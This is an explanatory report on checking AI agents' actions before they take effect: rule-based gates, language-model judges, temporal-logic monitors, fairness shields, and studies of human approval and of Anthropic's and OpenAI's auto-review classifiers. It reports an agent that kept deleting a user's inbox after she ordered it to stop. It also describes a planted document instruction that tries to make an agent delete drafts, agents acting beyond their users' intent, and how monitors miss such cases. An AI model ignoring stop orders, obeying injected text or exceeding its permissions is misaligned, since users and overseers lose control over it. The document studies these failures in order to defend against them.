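The written rule removed more than two thirds of the damage, even though it enforced nothing. The gate on irreversible actions did better by little more than one percentage point. Agents accepted the blame more often under the gate than under the rule, but the gate's software stopped many of them from acting on it.

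This does not show that a rule in a prompt generally works as well as a gate. Mao and colleagues wrote the rule for the specific failure they were testing, and the accusers did not try to argue the agent out of it. The agent could also open the gate by citing evidence, which left part of the decision with an agent whose judgement was in doubt. A gate that always waited for the user might have stopped more actions.

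The experiment also has a gap that matters for any comparison of this kind. Every accusation in it was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. The results show how much damage each remedy prevented but not how many justified corrections it would have held up. (The live-signal gate had a further advantage, because it used warning signs that the researchers had designed for the benchmark. A company would have to develop its own.)

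### Fast checks and false alarms

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured false alarms for agents that type commands into a computer. A command consists of a program's name and usually some options, and an agent may invent either. Althoubi assembled 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid, and the rest each had one of four errors: a nonexistent program, malformed syntax, a long option the program does not have, or a short option it does not have.

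The checker is ordinary code and uses no language model. It checks the syntax with the computer's own command interpreter, and looks for the program on the machine and for each option in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, taking a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command.

All the false alarms came from the check on options. Help texts are incomplete or hard for software to read, so the checker sometimes rejected an option that exists. The checks on syntax and program names caught half of all the errors and never rejected a valid command. Althoubi then had the checker abstain on the most ambiguous options, those with a single dash followed by several letters. This cut false alarms to 7%. The detection rate stayed at 95.8%, but it could not have fallen, because none of the invalid commands in the test contained an error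 in such an option. Outside the test, the checker would presumably miss some of these errors.

Whether a 7% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often agents make mistakes. Four fifths of the commands in the test were invalid, so 98% of the checker's alarms were correct. If an agent instead issued 1,000 commands, of which 10 were invalid, the checker would catch about 10 of them (9.6 on average) and also flag about 69 of the 990 valid ones. Only about one in eight of those 79 alarms would be correct. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, a person who had to review every alarm would spend most of the time on valid commands.

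Althoubi proposes blocking a command if its syntax or program name fails the check, but only warning the agent about a doubtful option. The agent can then reconsider and carry on. In the example, this blocks about 5 of the 10 invalid commands and no valid ones. The other 5 or so invalid commands are among about 74 warnings.

The checker tests whether the computer can run a command as written but has no information about what the agent is trying to achieve, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes. A similar check on the $400 refund would approve it after confirming that the order exists and that the amount is a number. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not try to get past the checker, much as commercial designers in Anderson's day assumed that they only had to contain accidents.

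In the same paper, Althoubi found that the form of a request to edit a program file can determine whether anything can catch a mistake. Some agents specify an edit by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". If someone has since added or removed a line higher up, the edit lands in the wrong place and produces no error message. This corrupted 99.1% of files in the test. Other agents name the function to be replaced, and 12.7% of these edits hit the wrong function even when nobody had touched the file, because two functions shared a name. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced worked much better, because an edit failed if the quotation no longer matched exactly, and the agent could try again.

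Requiring an exact quotation also blocks many edits: after changes to the file, only 17.6% succeeded. Accepting approximate matches raised the success rate to 97.7%, but 2.3% of edits then silently changed the wrong place, rising to 39% for edits with several separate parts. Althoubi's tool refuses an edit if its quotation is too short or matches more than one place, and it made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

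The shop's misdirected email, much like the edits to the wrong function, began with a shared name, in this case one that belonged to two customers. If the search tool accepted only an order number, or returned an error when a name matched two people, the email might not have gone to the wrong customer. A refund tool could also take the order number and the faulty item and calculate the amount itself, so that the agent could not enter a wrong one.

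### A language model as the judge

Many company rules are hard to turn into code. "Do not reveal one customer's details to another" is clear to a person, but a program would have to recognise those details however an email might phrase them. Google's semantic governance policies, released as a preview in November 2026, use a language model to apply such rules.

A manager writes the rules in ordinary English. When the agent's model proposes to use a tool, a gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent and passes it to the judge, along with the rules, the list of tools, the user's request and the conversation so far. The judge checks whether the proposal fits the user's request and whether it complies with the rules. If the proposal fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial message. One of Google Cloud's sample rules forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the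 judge should reject a refund of $89.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes an example from Google. A finance team's agent can search files, send emails and delete drafts, and its one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses inside the company. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the judge denies it because the user never asked for it. A fixed permission would have allowed the deletion, since the agent is normally permitted to delete drafts.

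Google acknowledges the judge's limits. The judge is a language model, so its verdict on the same proposal may vary. This conflicts with Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that every policy always give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. The judge also falls short of a reference monitor in one respect, because nobody can test a language model completely. Google records each verdict with the judge's reasons, which helps a reviewer but does not guarantee that the judge would reach the same verdict again.

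The judge can also use only the facts it receives. If a rule depends on the date the company announces its results, somebody has to put that date in the agent's instructions. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so the agent has to call its model without streaming.

Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains how a company can start in a flag-only mode, which Google calls a dry run. The setup instructions also configure the gateway to block requests when it can't reach the judge. This is safer for refunds, but a fault in the checking service then stops the agent's work too. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the checks.

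Each verdict takes another call to a language model, and a sample record on the same page shows 1,859 tokens for judging a single refund. Ordinary code can check a $75 limit faster and gives the same answer every time, as in Google's refund demonstration. The judge makes more sense for checking whether the email reveals anything about someone other than its recipient. Google recommends using the policies alongside permissions and other fixed controls.

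Google is also building checks into its own products that apply however the deployer has set up the agent. From February 2027, agents that connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive will have to use new interfaces, which check each request against the organisation's permissions and data rules. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), these interfaces also require the user to confirm sensitive steps such as sending an email. If the shop's agent had used Gmail, someone would have had to confirm the misdirected message before it was sent, but the draft would have looked normal, so they might have approved it anyway. Conventional programs can keep using the older interfaces, so the new checks depend on Google being able to tell agents from ordinary programs.

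## Which wrongs can be recognised at the moment of decision

A check before execution helps only if the information available at that moment shows that the action is wrong. An employee who confirms a misdirected email because the draft looks normal could stop the leak but lacks the information to recognise it. How early a wrong can be recognised depends on what kind of wrong it is.

| Where the wrong shows | Example | Earliest moment at which anyone can recognise it |
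| --- | --- | --- |
| In the single action | A $400 refund on a $40 order | When the request arrives |
| In the path | A second full refund for the same kettle | When the request arrives, if the software has kept a record of earlier steps |
| In the results | A refund for a "broken" kettle that works | When the kettle comes back |
| In the rate across many decisions | A lender's agent that refuses one group of applicants more often than another | After enough decisions to compare |

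Some wrongs in a single action take only arithmetic to find, and others take judgement. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, considers an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Someone has to decide whether a text contains personal data, and a language model doing this will sometimes be wrong. Ray shows that for any given rate of misses there is a lowest attainable rate of false alarms. No threshold or combination of rules that uses the same information can beat it, so a company that wants fewer errors of both kinds has to give the judge more information. (This holds as long as blocking an action does not change what the agent proposes next, which for real agents it often does.)

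Ray's assistant also has a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient. If the limit is $100, two transfers of $40 pass, but a third would bring the total to $120. The three requests are identical, so the gate can refuse the third only if it keeps a running total for each recipient and day, much as Kaptein and colleagues' leak policy tracks what the agent has read.

### Rules that break at a definite step

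Suppose the shop has a rule that the agent must not email anyone outside the company before a manager approves, and another that every invoice must eventually be paid. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why a gate can enforce the email rule but not the invoice rule.

Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program if its next step would break a rule, as reference monitors and firewalls do. Such a mechanism can base its decision only on the steps taken so far, and Schneider derived from this three conditions that a rule must meet to be enforceable this way. The rule must judge each run of the program without comparing it with other runs. A breach must be one that no later step can repair, because the program might stop before the repair. And every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

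Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property, meaning that some specific bad thing never happens. The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech. A rule that some good thing must eventually happen is a liveness property.

The email rule is a safety property. Sending an unapproved outside email breaks it at a definite step, and approval the next day does not undo the violation. The enforcement mechanism needs to distinguish only two states, "not yet approved" and "approved", and to halt the agent if it tries to send an outside email in the first state.

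The invoice rule has no such step. A late payment still satisfies it, and halting the agent would not get the invoice paid. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A mechanism can block the seller's other actions until the seller provides the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

A rule with a deadline, such as "Every invoice must be paid within 30 days", is a safety property because it is broken at a definite moment, in this case the end of the thirtieth day. A gate still can't enforce it, because halting the agent does not halt the clock. Schneider noticed this, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built a theory around it by separating actions that a mechanism can stop from those it can only observe. One of the paper's rules bars logins for three units of time after a failure, which a mechanism can enforce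 by refusing the login. Another requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. When three units have passed without a delivery, the rule is not yet broken, but the next tick of the clock breaks it whatever the mechanism does. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

Schneider's condition that each run be judged by itself also affects rules against leaks. Whether an email reveals something from a customer's file depends on whether the email would have been different if the file had been different, and a single run can't show that. Schneider points out that mechanisms said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, such as one that bars all messages after the program has read a file. This prevents the leak but also stops acceptable runs, as Kaptein and colleagues' leak policy would at the shop.

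### Holding actions back

Schneider's mechanisms can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action and insert it later. Such a monitor lets the program continue as if its action had gone ahead, but holds the action back until the whole sequence complies with the policy. Databases do something similar when they make a group of changes visible only after all of them are complete.

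By holding actions back, a monitor can enforce some rules that it could not enforce by halting the agent. Suppose every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor holds a refund until the agent tries to send the confirmation, then releases both. If the agent never tries, the refund never goes out.

Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this technique can enforce renewal properties. An endless run complies with such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to points where nothing is outstanding. Some sensible runs don't. Suppose the agent issues refund 1, then refund 2, confirms refund 1, issues refund 3, confirms refund 2, and so on. It eventually confirms every refund, but one is always outstanding. A monitor that holds the agent's actions until no refund is outstanding, and releases them in their original order, would never release anything.

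The technique also fails when the agent needs a real response. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide against sending it. The shop would face the same problem if its confirmation had to quote a reference number that the payment company issues only after the refund. A monitor may also lack the secret key needed to insert an action, which could prevent it from paying a forgotten invoice on the agent's behalf.

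Ray examined gates that must decide before an irreversible action and leave compliant runs alone. Schneider's limits apply again to these gates. If the gate releases a refund, the agent may never send the confirmation, and if the gate blocks it, it may stop an agent that was about to send one. Letting the gate rewrite actions does not make any more rules enforceable. The shop would do better to build one tool that issues the refund and sends the confirmation, so that the agent cannot do one without the other.

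Most current systems guarantee less than even these theorems allow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that methods for monitoring agents as they run give guarantees for only one step or a short sequence of steps. It adds that no current system can reliably go, at scale, from checking that each action is safe to ensuring that the whole task is.

### Rewriting a rule after each step

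Alamdari and colleagues developed TRAC, a method for checking rules about the order of events. After each step, it returns one of the three verdicts from the example of shipping before payment. A rule is violated if no continuation could satisfy it, satisfied if no continuation could break it, and undecided ("not settled yet") otherwise.

TRAC divides the work in two. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step and reports which facts from a fixed list are true, such as "the agent issued a refund" or "a manager approved". Ordinary code then updates the rule. People write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time to "and", "or" and "not". Two rules for the shop might be:

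A: ¬email U approved

B: ◇(refund ∧ ○◇confirm)

Rule A forbids sending outside email until a manager approves, and requires that approval to come at some point. Rule B requires a refund at some point and a confirmation at some later step. U means "until", ◇ means "eventually", ○ means "from the next step" and ¬ means "not".

The code splits each rule into what must be true now and what must be true later. "X until Y" holds if Y is true now, or if X is true now and the rule holds from the next step on. "Eventually X" holds if X is true now or the rule holds from the next step on. Suppose the agent looks up the order, refunds $40 and then emails the confirmation without asking a manager.

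| Step | What remains of rule A | Verdict on A | What remains of rule B | Verdict on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Look up the order | ¬email U approved | Undecided | ◇(refund ∧ ○◇confirm) | Undecided |
| 2. Refund $40 | ¬email U approved | Undecided | ◇confirm | Undecided |
| 3. Email the confirmation | False | Violated | True | Satisfied |

At step 1 none of the facts is true, so both rules carry over unchanged. At step 2 the refund meets the first half of rule B, and only the confirmation remains. The code is left with "◇confirm or rule B", which shortens to ◇confirm because anything that satisfies rule B also satisfies ◇confirm. At step 3 there is an email and no approval, so both ways of satisfying rule A fail, but the same email satisfies rule B.

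The code does not have to reread the path, because the remaining rule contains everything that still matters. A person can also read the remaining rule, and TRAC records each step that changed it, so a reviewer can see how TRAC reached its verdict. A variant restarts the rule after each verdict to detect further violations.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is right if the labeller reports no false facts and omits no relevant ones. If a customer falsely writes "your manager has already approved this" and the labeller records the approval as a fact, the code will mark rule A as satisfied and let every later email through.

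Even a true label can mislead if it is too broad. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that checks a draft passport application and finds it ready. The applicant then edits a required field. The successful check remains in the agent's context, but it applies to the earlier draft. Likewise, if the shop's manager approves an email and the agent then rewrites it, the label needs to record which text the manager approved.

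A monitor may also be late to detect that a rule has become impossible to satisfy. Suppose a number must rise at every step and must eventually equal 2. If it goes from 0 to 3, it can never equal 2, but a monitor that looks only at past steps would find only that it has not equalled 2 yet. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a test of whether any continuation could still satisfy what remains of the rule, which detects a violation at the earliest possible moment. It also divides "undecided" into two verdicts, depending on whether the rule would count as satisfied if the run ended now. When an agent has issued a refund and not yet confirmed it, rule B is violated for now but can still be satisfied. For rules that involve arithmetic, the general problem is undecidable, so no method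 can always reach a verdict.

### Auditing the log

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judge a log directly. They used three simulated environments, in which agents plan truck deliveries of 20 packages, cook a meal in a text-based game, or carry out a science task with a thermometer. The rules concern order and timing. One package must arrive before another, an agent may pick up the knife only if it uses it within four steps, and an agent that opens a door must go through it at the next step.

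The logs came from language-model agents that were told to follow the rules but sometimes broke them. Some judges received only the log and the rules in English, others also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third group received all of this plus a list of the facts that were true at each step. In the TRAC runs, a language model labelled the steps and code did the rest. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs by how well it found the real violations without reporting false ones.

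TRAC scored highest throughout, and small models working as its labellers outperformed the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges the correct facts did not reliably improve their judgments. They seem to have interpreted the individual events correctly but made errors about how the events related over time.

A controlled test supports this. The researchers generated logs of random observations, such as a red oval alongside a deer, and asked models whether one event occurred and another followed later. The gap between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and fell towards guessing. The strongest models handled this simple rule well, but with a rule made of many branching sequences, their accuracy also fell as the gap grew. It also fell when they had to check more rules or track more objects at once.

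The comparison favours TRAC in two ways. The researchers defined the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels, so only mislabelling could make it wrong. They also translated the rules for the cooking and science tasks into logic by hand, and a company would have to do the same or trust a program to do it. Labelling was nearly perfect in the science task but only 77% to 79% accurate in the truck task, so it is odd that the paper calls language models "highly effective" labellers without qualification.

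The auditing models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The models in the controlled test also had no tools. A current model that could write and run a short program to check the order of events would be doing much the same thing as TRAC, so the case for leaving counting and ordering to code does not depend on models staying weak.

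### Predicting a violation

An ordinary monitor reports a violation of rule A only once the email exists. For their experiments on prevention, Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. The monitor has the model generate several possible continuations, checks each against the rule, and uses the share that break it as the risk estimate. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways.

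With resampling, the model produces five alternative outputs and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. The reminder, described earlier, gives what remains of the threatened rule in plain language. With substitution, another model chooses the next step. In the experiment, this was the same model with a different prompt, which included an instruction to follow the rules but did not mention the task.

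The researchers ran each method 40 times in each of the three environments, using a simpler truck problem with five packages and replacing the thermometer task with paint mixing. The agents received the rules at every step, even without a monitor. The interventions lowered violation rates overall, and at least one helped for every combination of model and environment. The agents still did about as well at their tasks. The size of the improvement varied and no single intervention worked best everywhere, so a company would have to test which one suits its own agent.

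These results do not show how much the method would help the strongest agents, because the researchers deliberately chose models weak enough to break rules fairly often. The forecasts also assume that the agent receives no new input during the steps they cover. That is reasonable for a truck plan, but a customer can write anything in the next three messages, including something that leads the agent to break a rule.

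TRAC can also enforce only rules that someone has expressed as patterns of events. Alamdari and colleagues warn that whoever writes the rules chooses what to watch and whose interests count, and that too much confidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

### Wrongs that appear in the results

Two customers send a shop the same message and similar photographs of a broken kettle. One kettle arrived broken, and the other broke when the customer dropped it. Nothing in the agent's path distinguishes the two cases, so better rules about the path will not help the agent tell them apart.

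Alglave and Cousot prove a general version of this. A guard that never lets a wrong action through can accept an observation only if every situation that could produce it is acceptable. It can therefore accept all the right actions only if situations that produce the same observation always call for the same decision. A guard that never pays a false claim would have to refuse both customers.

The shop can give the guard more information. It could ask for the kettle back and inspect it before paying the refund, but honest customers would have to wait. Sometimes a trial run is enough to reveal the problem. At Bee Cheng Hiang, anyone who opened the test email could probably have seen the exposed addresses. But a lender cannot see a borrower's repayments before making the loan.

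It is also debatable whether all these decisions were wrong. If the agent followed a sensible policy and the customer lied well, the refund had a bad result but may have been the right choice on the evidence. Someone who judges it later has to separate what went wrong from what the agent could have known. If the shop refused every claim that might be false, it would mistreat many honest customers to avoid a few losses of $40.

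### Wrongs that appear in rates

Discrimination can be clear across many decisions even when it can't be seen in any one of them. Suppose a lender's agent accepts 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 175 of 500 from group B. At group A's rate, 75 more people from group B would have had a loan. But the file of each of the 325 people refused from group B may contain a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, so no one can tell from a single file whether that applicant is one of the 75.

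The gap alone does not prove discrimination either, since the groups may differ in income or debt. The lender would have to compare applicants with similar finances, which requires even more decisions.

If each application is a separate run, a gate cannot enforce the rule, by Schneider's theorem, because the rule compares runs with one another. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give the simpler example of a rule that a program's average running time should be three seconds, which no single run can break.

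A lender can avoid this problem by treating the whole series of decisions as one run. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a program that counts applicants and acceptances in each group and overrules some decisions so that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is within a limit after a fixed number of decisions. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, the limit is 10 percentage points, and the program does not change group A's 250 acceptances. Group B then needs at least 200. If the agent has accepted only 180 of the first 480 applicants from group B, the program must accept all of the last 20, regardless of their applications. If the agent has accepted fewer than 180, the limit can no longer be met. The program therefore has to intervene early, and it chooses its changes to minimise their expected cost.

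*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the same method, gives an example in which the acceptance rate over the first 1,000 decisions is 50% for group A and 35% for group B. The program would then allow rates of 50% and 72% over the next 1,000. If equal numbers from group B apply each time, its rate over both periods is 53.5%, close to group A's. But the people refused in the first period gain nothing, while group B applicants in the second are more likely to be accepted than they were. The method corrects the rate without identifying or repairing any particular unfair refusal. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) aims to keep rates fair with high probability in the short term and have them settle at a fair level in the long run. According to the paper, most earlier research on runtime fairness only detects unfairness.

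With an AI, unlike a human loan officer, the lender can change only the applicant's group, or a name that suggests it, and run the same application again. If the decision changes, the lender has evidence of discrimination in a single case before it sends the refusal. This check falls outside Schneider's theorem, which covers only mechanisms that have no information about how the program would have behaved otherwise. Schneider acknowledged that such information would give a mechanism more power and left open how much. However, agents vary from run to run, so a single changed decision may be due to chance and the lender would have to repeat the test. The test would also miss an agent that disadvantages a group through something else in the file, such as a postcode.

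### What the evaluator knows and the gate can do

A monitor also works on a finished log, so an evaluator can recognise everything a gate could have, provided the log contains the same facts. The evaluator can also see what happened next. Someone reviewing the kettle refund may have the returned kettle on the desk, and someone reviewing a loan may have three years of repayments. Neither is available when a gate has to decide. But a reviewer can only respond to a refund that the gate could have stopped.

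Even with the extra knowledge available afterwards, an evaluator cannot see the results of an action that was never carried out. A lender can find out which of its borrowers failed to repay but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. If its agent is too cautious about some group of applicants, the lender cannot detect the mistake from its repayment records.

Similarly, old logs are an unreliable guide to how a new gate would perform. Ray shows that when blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, logs recorded without the gate may not reveal how often it would miss violations or stop proper actions. Suppose the shop tests a new limit on single refunds on last year's log. It can count the $400 refunds that the limit would have stopped, but not the times the agent would have responded to the refusal by requesting ten refunds of $40.

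## What an intervention needs in order to work

Suppose the shop's software compares every refund with the price of the order and marks the $400 request as wrong. The $400 can still go out if the software marks it too late or warns someone who can't cancel a refund. An intervention works only if, before the point of commitment, someone or something has a usable signal that the action is wrong, enough time to act on it, the authority to stop the action, and a rule that determines what to do.

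### How each condition fails

The employee who approves the misdirected email because the draft looks normal gets no signal that anything is wrong. A signal can also arrive in time but be useless. If the software gives the email a risk score of 0.8 and no reason, the manager deciding whether to approve it doesn't know what to look for.

An intervention can fail because it comes too late. For example, an agent sends an email to the wrong address, and a program detects the mistake right away and texts the manager. If she reads the text two minutes later, she can't stop the email, because Gmail allows at most 30 seconds to undo a send.

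An employee lacks authority when they see the $400 refund waiting and know that the kettle cost $40, but only the finance team can cancel refunds and the finance team has gone home. The owner of an agent can lack authority over it too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm with her before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox. She saw this and told it to stop, but her order only added text to the model's input, and the agent kept going.

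A person who intervenes needs a rule for deciding the case, as well as a warning, time to act and the authority to stop the decision. Suppose a manager pauses a $400 refund that her shop's AI agent is about to issue, and reads that the kettle scalded the customer, who wants compensation. The shop has never decided whether the agent may pay compensation, or who decides if it may not. The manager has the other three things she needs, but without a rule she lets the refund through because the customer is waiting.

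Ordinary code that enforces a $100 limit easily meets three of the conditions, because it runs in milliseconds, holds the request and contains the rule. It is weaker on the signal, because it can recognise only what someone has written a test for. A person can recognise much more, which is why companies often have one review decisions before they are carried out.

### A person at the gate

Human approval can meet all four conditions if the manager has enough time for each request. The software waits for her answer, she can refuse, and she knows the shop's rules, but the time she has for each request depends on how many there are. If the agent sends her 500 requests a day and she spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes four hours and ten minutes. If one refund in 500 is wrong, she spends all of that time to find one mistake.

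People go faster than that. In an experiment by Yan, participants who had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions took 142 seconds, or just under eight seconds an action. At that pace the manager would finish 500 requests in 66 minutes, but she wouldn't have time to open each order and compare the amounts.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this problem to decades of research on automation. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The manager sees a request for $400 and assumes that the agent had a reason. Another part is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention when they approve one request after another.

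Loss of situational awareness is slower. Situational awareness means perceiving and understanding the state of whatever one is supposed to control. A manager who answers complaints herself knows what kettles cost and which customers have written before, but after a year of approving an agent's answers she may know neither. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more the machine does, the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when she has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to do it. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, general use of chatbots and developers' accounts of their own work, so it supports the mechanism better than any estimate of how large the effect is.

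*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the failure, which it calls "oversight saturation," can go unnoticed for a long time. A manager who approves everything without reading produces the same record as one who reads carefully while the agent makes no mistakes.

### What people approve

The largest body of data concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

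Neither figure proves carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if one in five hundred were wrong. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are more informative. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched the checks off at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People seem to move the same way as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with several hundred sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, up from about 5%. They had moved from approving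 each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for a program that takes an hour to write, but a refund leaves almost no time to interrupt.

To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

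Fatigue is visible in that fall, but most of the failure was there from the start, when testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since the article announces that a model will replace these requests by default.

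A much lower figure also circulates, that people answering yes-or-no prompts miss about a third of risky commands. It comes from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which reports on some 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game's creator says it is not an academic study.

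Its breakdown by type of command is more useful than the headline result. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of those that reached outside the task, for instance to read a file of passwords. The threat they approved most often, 64.7% of the time, looked like a routine analysis of the project but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The game displayed that script just above the request, but most players did not use this information.

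The players also refused many harmless commands. In 45% of cases they blocked one that clears out old build files, and in 59% they blocked one that sets an internal download address. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Yan's experiment covered everyday tasks and people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of the unnecessary ones. Some of those were mild, and most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, so 40% is not a rate of harm.

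| Study | How common the bad requests were | Share of bad requests that people approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 40% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | About a third |
| Anthropic | One request in a session | 86% |

People approved a much larger share of bad requests where such requests were rare. The three studies differ in many other ways, so rarity can't explain the whole difference. It is a plausible cause, though, since a player who has just seen two threats expects a third. The shop manager's situation would be closer to that of Anthropic's testers, with hundreds of proper refunds between mistakes.

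### Rules that people write for themselves

Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This ought to help, because people decide without time pressure and the software then enforces their decisions.

The rules made things worse. Participants who had them let through 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions as the actions came up, and they approved 67% of the actions they were shown. Every private-information action in the experiment was unnecessary, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

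Yan can't say why these participants approved more. They saw only the requests their own rules sent them, and Yan recruited some of them later to fill the group, although the result was similar among those the software had assigned at random. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already taken care of the matter. They felt as much in control as everyone else.

A shop that configures its agent to ask before sending any email still has no rule for which emails to send, so someone has to decide each time, often while busy with other work.

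### A model in place of the person

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examines five commercial agents, finds that the companies tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, which is to let a model judge the actions. OpenAI introduced such a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Most of Codex's actions run in a sealed environment without review, and a separate agent decides on those that would cross that environment's boundary. The reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

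Anthropic's version is called auto mode. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic says it works in two stages: the first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards approval.

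The second stage trades one error for the other. With the first stage alone, the classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both, it wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. (The dangerous ones were 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, so 17% is about nine misses.)

| Test of Anthropic's classifier | Misses | False alarms |
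| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ambiguous requests, only the actions that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

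The last two rows come from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target was not, such as an instruction to cancel "my stale job" when there were several similar jobs. Of the 253 actions that followed, 93 took a route that the classifier doesn't check, which accounts for part of the 81%. The researchers designed the requests to be hard and warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's. They tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

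Both sets of results suggest that the classifier is weak at judging what the user has agreed to. In the misses from Anthropic's own tests, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One case from the company's incident log closely resembles the shop's misdirected email. A user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's. Anthropic designed auto mode to block mistakes of this kind, but Ji and colleagues found that it often did not.

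In Claude Code, auto mode's classifier treats the user's messages as authorisation because the user is the person whose consent matters. If a shop copied this design, its agent's messages would come from customers, and a customer who demands a $400 refund can't authorise the shop to pay it. The shop would therefore have to give the classifier the shop's refund policy, as companies do with Google's judge.

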